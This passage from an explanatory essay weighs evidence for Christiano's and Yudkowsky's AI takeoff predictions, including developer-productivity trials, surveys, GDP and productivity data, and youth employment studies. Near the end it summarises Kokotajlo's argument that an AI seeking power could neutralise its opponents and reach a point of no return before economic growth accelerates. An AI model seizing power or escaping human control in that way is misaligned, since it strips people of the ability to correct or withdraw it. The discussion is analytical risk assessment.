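METR estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these data alone don't establish that AI helped. Taken at face value, an 18% time saving means that a developer completes about 22% more tasks per hour. That time saving is smaller than the labour savings of nearly 30% in Acemoglu's calculation.

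METR reports these results as changes in the time taken, −18% and −4%, but confusingly calls the first a "speedup of -18%". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged" from the first trial. The reviewers seem to have read −18% as another slowdown, when the estimate had changed sign.

The change from 19% more time to 18% less is less certain than its size suggests, because the two intervals overlap slightly and six of the original developers did not return. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the new data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

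The problem is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some declined to participate. METR thinks the lower pay probably made this worse, since the first trial had paid $150 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

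This could hide a speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 24%, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, METR will measure a saving of 10%.

For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. The argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI will help with most, and the first trial gave good reason to doubt this. But a reanalysis of the new data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD 2026), suggests that they have some idea. It found a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit, compared with 6% overall. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%. The missing tasks would therefore probably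 have raised METR's estimate, but we can't tell by how much from the remaining tasks.

METR found other problems too. Some developers did not finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on something else, and then found it hard to say how long either had taken. Some produced work of different quality with and without AI. These problems will probably get worse as AI improves, because it will be harder to find programmers who will work without it. This kind of trial may therefore fail just when Christiano expects the effects to become large.

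### Self-reports and finished software

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about how AI had changed their work, and published the results in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The survey also included several questions about the value of respondents' work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. Respondents put this multiple at 1.3 for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

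The gap between speed and value is plausible. A researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is a huge gain in speed, but a small gain in value if the researcher would sensibly have skipped the dashboard without AI. Value is the better measure for Christiano's argument, which is about usefulness.

METR warns against taking these answers at face value. Participants in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check public work from two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do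 so. The survey's gradual rise from 1.3 to 2 fits Christiano's prediction, but respondents gave the 1.3 figure from memory a year later.

Records of actual work don't depend on developers' memories. The research group Epoch AI examined the contributions of 41 core developers to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the model Christiano discussed in 2021. It asked AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, in the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which a developer contributed included work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The share was about 1% at the end of 2025, so METR's second trial may have been too early to catch the rise. But Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the developers would have built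 less or built it differently.

Writing code faster also doesn't guarantee more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared how work changed at 718 firms as they adopted AI tools at different times. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise as much. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which other developers check each change. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* likewise describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release proportionally more software. *Vibe Coding* cites telemetry from 22,000 developers in which review time and bugs grew several times faster than individual productivity.

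Suppose writing and reviewing code each take half the effort. If AI makes writing three times as fast but doesn't speed up reviewing, output rises by only 50%. Even instant writing would at most double it. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about the whole economy, that slow institutions will keep AI's gains out of GDP. But a company can change how it reviews code much more easily than a country can change its laws, and AI may learn to do much of the reviewing itself. If it does, the gains developers already report could start to show up in finished software.

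## Output and employment statistics, and how each side reads them

If AI makes people more productive, the effect should eventually appear in national statistics. The United States is the obvious place to look because the largest AI companies are American and do much of their building there. US GDP grew at an annualized rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The government had first estimated 3.4%. Second-quarter growth was 2.2%.

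The 4.3% figure is annualized, so the economy grew by about 1% in three months. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average annualized rate since 1947 at 3.1%. Growth was below 3.4% in each of the previous three quarters and 0.2% at the end of 2025, so GDP probably rose by no more than 2.5% over the whole year.

Christiano's 10% marker would require a full year of growth at more than twice the third quarter's pace, and his four-year doubling would require four years at more than four times that pace. Both thresholds are for world output, of which the US produces only about a quarter. If the rest of the world grew by 3%, the US would have to grow by about 31% for world output to grow by 10%.

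### Data centers and imports

Some of the recent US growth comes from building data centers rather than from using AI. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annualized rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

Much of this equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending and then subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $70 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $30 million. The economist James Hamilton writes in the Econbrowser post that AI investment contributed a lot to growth, but that its net contribution after imports was more modest. He attributes most of the improvement over the second quarter to inventories,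 which are goods that companies produced but had not yet sold. The later revision to 4.3% suggests a somewhat larger role for AI, since Brown reports that it reflected stronger business investment, including in AI and software, as well as consumer spending.

Imports don't matter for Christiano's criterion, which concerns world output, because a chip made in Taiwan counts wherever it ends up. But the investment is small relative to world output, which is more than $110 trillion. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft has been rising by roughly $240 billion a year. Even if all of that increase were additional output, it would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth. Some of it isn't additional, since Rainey reports that data centers have displaced home building.

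### Productivity and adoption

Productivity statistics come closer to measuring the effects of using AI. US labour productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is about the average since 1947. Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026) explained the recent strength of productivity without mentioning AI. They said output was growing well while weak hiring held down hours worked.

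The official figure doesn't isolate AI's contribution, but revenue gives a rough idea of its size. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue was about $22 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is $88 billion at an annual rate, or about 0.3% of US GDP. If all their customers were American, and AI raised those customers' output by exactly what they paid for it, using AI would have added about 0.3 percentage points to growth. The true contribution could be larger, since other companies sell AI too, or smaller, since many customers are abroad, and revenue can overstate or understate the value of AI's output. A contribution of 0.3 points would be more than four times Acemoglu's yearly estimate, but it would be very hard to detect in the official figure, which fluctuates for many other reasons.

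Many businesses don't use AI. About a quarter of US businesses do, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, 67% reported using generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The French figure is higher partly because it leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees and includes firms that were only experimenting.

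Only 31% of the French firms using AI said they had already seen productivity gains, which is about one firm in five overall. The firms expected larger gains within three years. 38% cited a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using AI more. Yudkowsky explained small effects a bit differently, saying that regulators would stand in the way. A firm that can't think of a use for AI may find one when the models improve or when someone sells it a finished product, without any change in the law.

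### Jobs for young workers

Employment statistics show a larger change, but only for one group. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less-exposed occupations. The paper uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of US workers, and ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could affect.

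The 19% is a relative figure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. If the two groups had started equal in size, total employment of young workers would hardly have changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no widespread job displacement.

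There are some good reasons to think AI is partly responsible for the gap. It has widened since July 2025, when it was 15%, even though interest rates peaked long before then, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and say they can't tell how much of the gap AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version that found a 16% decline, argued that the study's diagnosis was flawed and that something other than AI was the more plausible explanation.

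A French study found a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, examined permanent contracts in more than 1,500 occupations. The researchers had a language model score how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, and used official records from January 2019 to March 2026 to compare hiring in the most and least exposed occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that since November 2022, hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap was much smaller for older workers.

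Hiring can fall without employment falling, because firms have fewer vacancies to fill when fewer people leave. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. This evidence fits a frozen job market at least as well as it fits AI replacing people, although AI could be one reason for the freeze.

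A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling Canadian youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Young people tend to suffer first whenever firms stop recruiting, so their difficulties alone don't point to AI. Comparing more and less exposed jobs might reveal an effect of AI, but the results differ between countries. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

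Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, that would not show the faster growth Christiano predicted, because firms can hire fewer junior staff without producing much more.

### Do small effects favor Yudkowsky?

Some people who side with Yudkowsky think the small economic effects count in his favor. In online discussions in 2025 and 2026, they pointed out that by 2025 AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and that anyone could buy access to highly capable models. They argued that most people in 2021 would have been surprised that AI this good was having so little effect on the economy. In their view, Christiano should be more surprised than Yudkowsky, because he expected the economic effects to grow along with AI's abilities.

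The Olympiad is also awkward for Christiano because he lost a bet with Yudkowsky on when AI would win gold. Christiano had said in advance that such a result might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends on engineering effort and social factors rather than on steady scaling. The result is evidence that abilities can arrive sooner than he expects, but it is weaker evidence about economic effects, because hardly anyone pays for solutions to Olympiad problems.

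One writer pointed out in a 2026 reply that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4% of US GDP and had been tripling every year. Anthropic and OpenAI alone now earn about that much. The writer grants that Christiano seems to have expected more than $10 trillion in revenue before AI could easily take over the world, and that this now looks unlikely. But the writer expects revenue to pass $1 trillion by then, considers $10 trillion plausible, and concludes that the outcome is closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's on a log scale.

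Yudkowsky never gave a figure. If he would have guessed $10 billion, $1 trillion is 100 times his guess but a tenth of Christiano's, which makes it closer to Christiano's. If he would have guessed $100 billion, it is ten times his guess and a tenth of Christiano's, so neither is closer. He thought a $1 trillion AI industry was possible before AGI, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor either man at that size. It would favor Christiano at $10 trillion.

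People on Yudkowsky's side answered that 0.4% of GDP is a lot of money but surprisingly little for models this capable. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, agrees with both points, calling current revenue crazy high for such a young technology and crazy low compared with what the models' benchmark scores seem to imply.

There are two possible explanations for that gap. One is that today's models are close to AGI but such systems don't change the economy much, which would count against Christiano's claim that an AI slightly worse than AGI would have almost as large an effect. The other is that benchmarks exaggerate how close the models are. A model can win a mathematics contest and still be unable to do most of an accountant's job, in which case its modest effect on the economy is about what Christiano should expect. We can't tell from the statistics alone which explanation is right, though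 the French firms that lack use cases are weak evidence for the second.

Delay could also explain part of the gap. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt note that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer required costly reorganization, and that such a technology may at first reduce output. Delay is a good reason not to conclude from today's figures that AI will never matter much, but it is not a defense of Christiano's prediction. If companies need ten years to reorganize around AI and developers need three to build AGI, the economy will look fairly normal when AGI arrives.

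Many economists expect something like this, at least for the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected AI to be far more capable by 2030, but US GDP and total factor productivity to stay close to their historical trends. If they are right about growth and AGI arrives around 2030, Christiano's prediction will be wrong.

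Small economic effects need not mean that AI's abilities will jump suddenly. The economist Eli Dourado doubts that AI will soon transform the economy. In a discussion of his essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a reader argued that if AI has little effect on output, we should expect a slow takeoff without much economic effect, not a fast one. AI's abilities could improve steadily for years while building permits, medical licensing and similar obstacles kept most of the benefit out of GDP. Christiano would then be right about technical progress and Yudkowsky about the economy. If output then doubled in a single year, it would still be a fast takeoff by the doubling criterion.

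### Whether takeoff has begun

Another view is that the evidence doesn't yet favor either side because takeoff hasn't started. Neither of the doublings in Christiano's criterion has begun, and AI has had no discernible effect on world output.

Others say that takeoff has begun, but under conditions nobody had modeled. People used to think of takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence. Instead, developers built systems that are better than most people at some things and much worse at others, and that already speed up programming and mathematics. One reply is that Christiano's claim was about society, not about what AI could do in a laboratory, and AI clearly hasn't transformed society yet. Anyone who thinks takeoff is already well under way, or that AGI is a year or two off, should therefore expect takeoff to be fast in his sense. At least one participant was willing to bet at 2:1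 odds that Christiano's prediction would fail, though he acknowledged that the terms would be hard to settle because the world might end before the bet was resolved.

Nonetheless, if people in 2021 had known how good AI would be in 2026, many would have guessed that one of the doublings had already started, or at least that it was clear which would come first. It is still unclear, which is mild evidence for Yudkowsky because AI's abilities have outpaced its economic effects by more than most people expected.

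### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast, argues that world output is the wrong thing to measure because what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That could happen when an AI seizes power, or earlier, for example when a company deploys a dangerous system that nobody can later withdraw.

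He argues that faster growth and the point of no return both result from AI's abilities, but they may depend on different abilities and follow after different delays. To raise world output, companies have to install AI in factories, offices and hospitals worldwide, which could take years. An AI seeking power only has to neutralize its opponents. The point of no return could therefore come first, even if the technology for faster growth existed several years before the dangerous AI did.

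Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet the growth of world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. Someone tracking world output in 1700 would have noticed very little, although by then it was probably too late for other societies to reverse European dominance. Kokotajlo admits the analogy is far from perfect, and it shows only that power can shift before growth accelerates.

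This objection is compatible with Christiano's prediction. World output could still double over four years before it doubles in one, even if the point of no return comes before both doublings. Christiano would then be right about the economy, but his prediction would be much less reassuring, because the years of visible, rapid growth would come too late to serve as a warning.

Kokotajlo reports that he discussed this with Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano's best reply was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. A company can deliver a new model to customers over the internet in a day, whereas a new steam engine had to be built and installed. AI could therefore speed up the economy in the months or years before anyone develops a substantially better version.

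So far, the evidence supports only part of this reply. AI companies have increased their revenue more than fivefold in a year, which would have been very hard for a maker of steam engines. But buying AI is quicker than reorganizing a business around it, and only about a fifth of the French firms had seen any gain in productivity. Better models also keep arriving within months, so Christiano can be right only if the economy responds very quickly to each one.

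Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by what happens before the point of no return, including whether there are warning shots, whether people recognize the risks and whether many groups have powerful AI or only a few. These are closer to what people worry about, but much harder to measure. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* instead follows direct measures of economic impact, because it treats leading indicators as more speculative. Output is the right measure for testing Christiano's prediction, but it could easily come too late for deciding when to worry.
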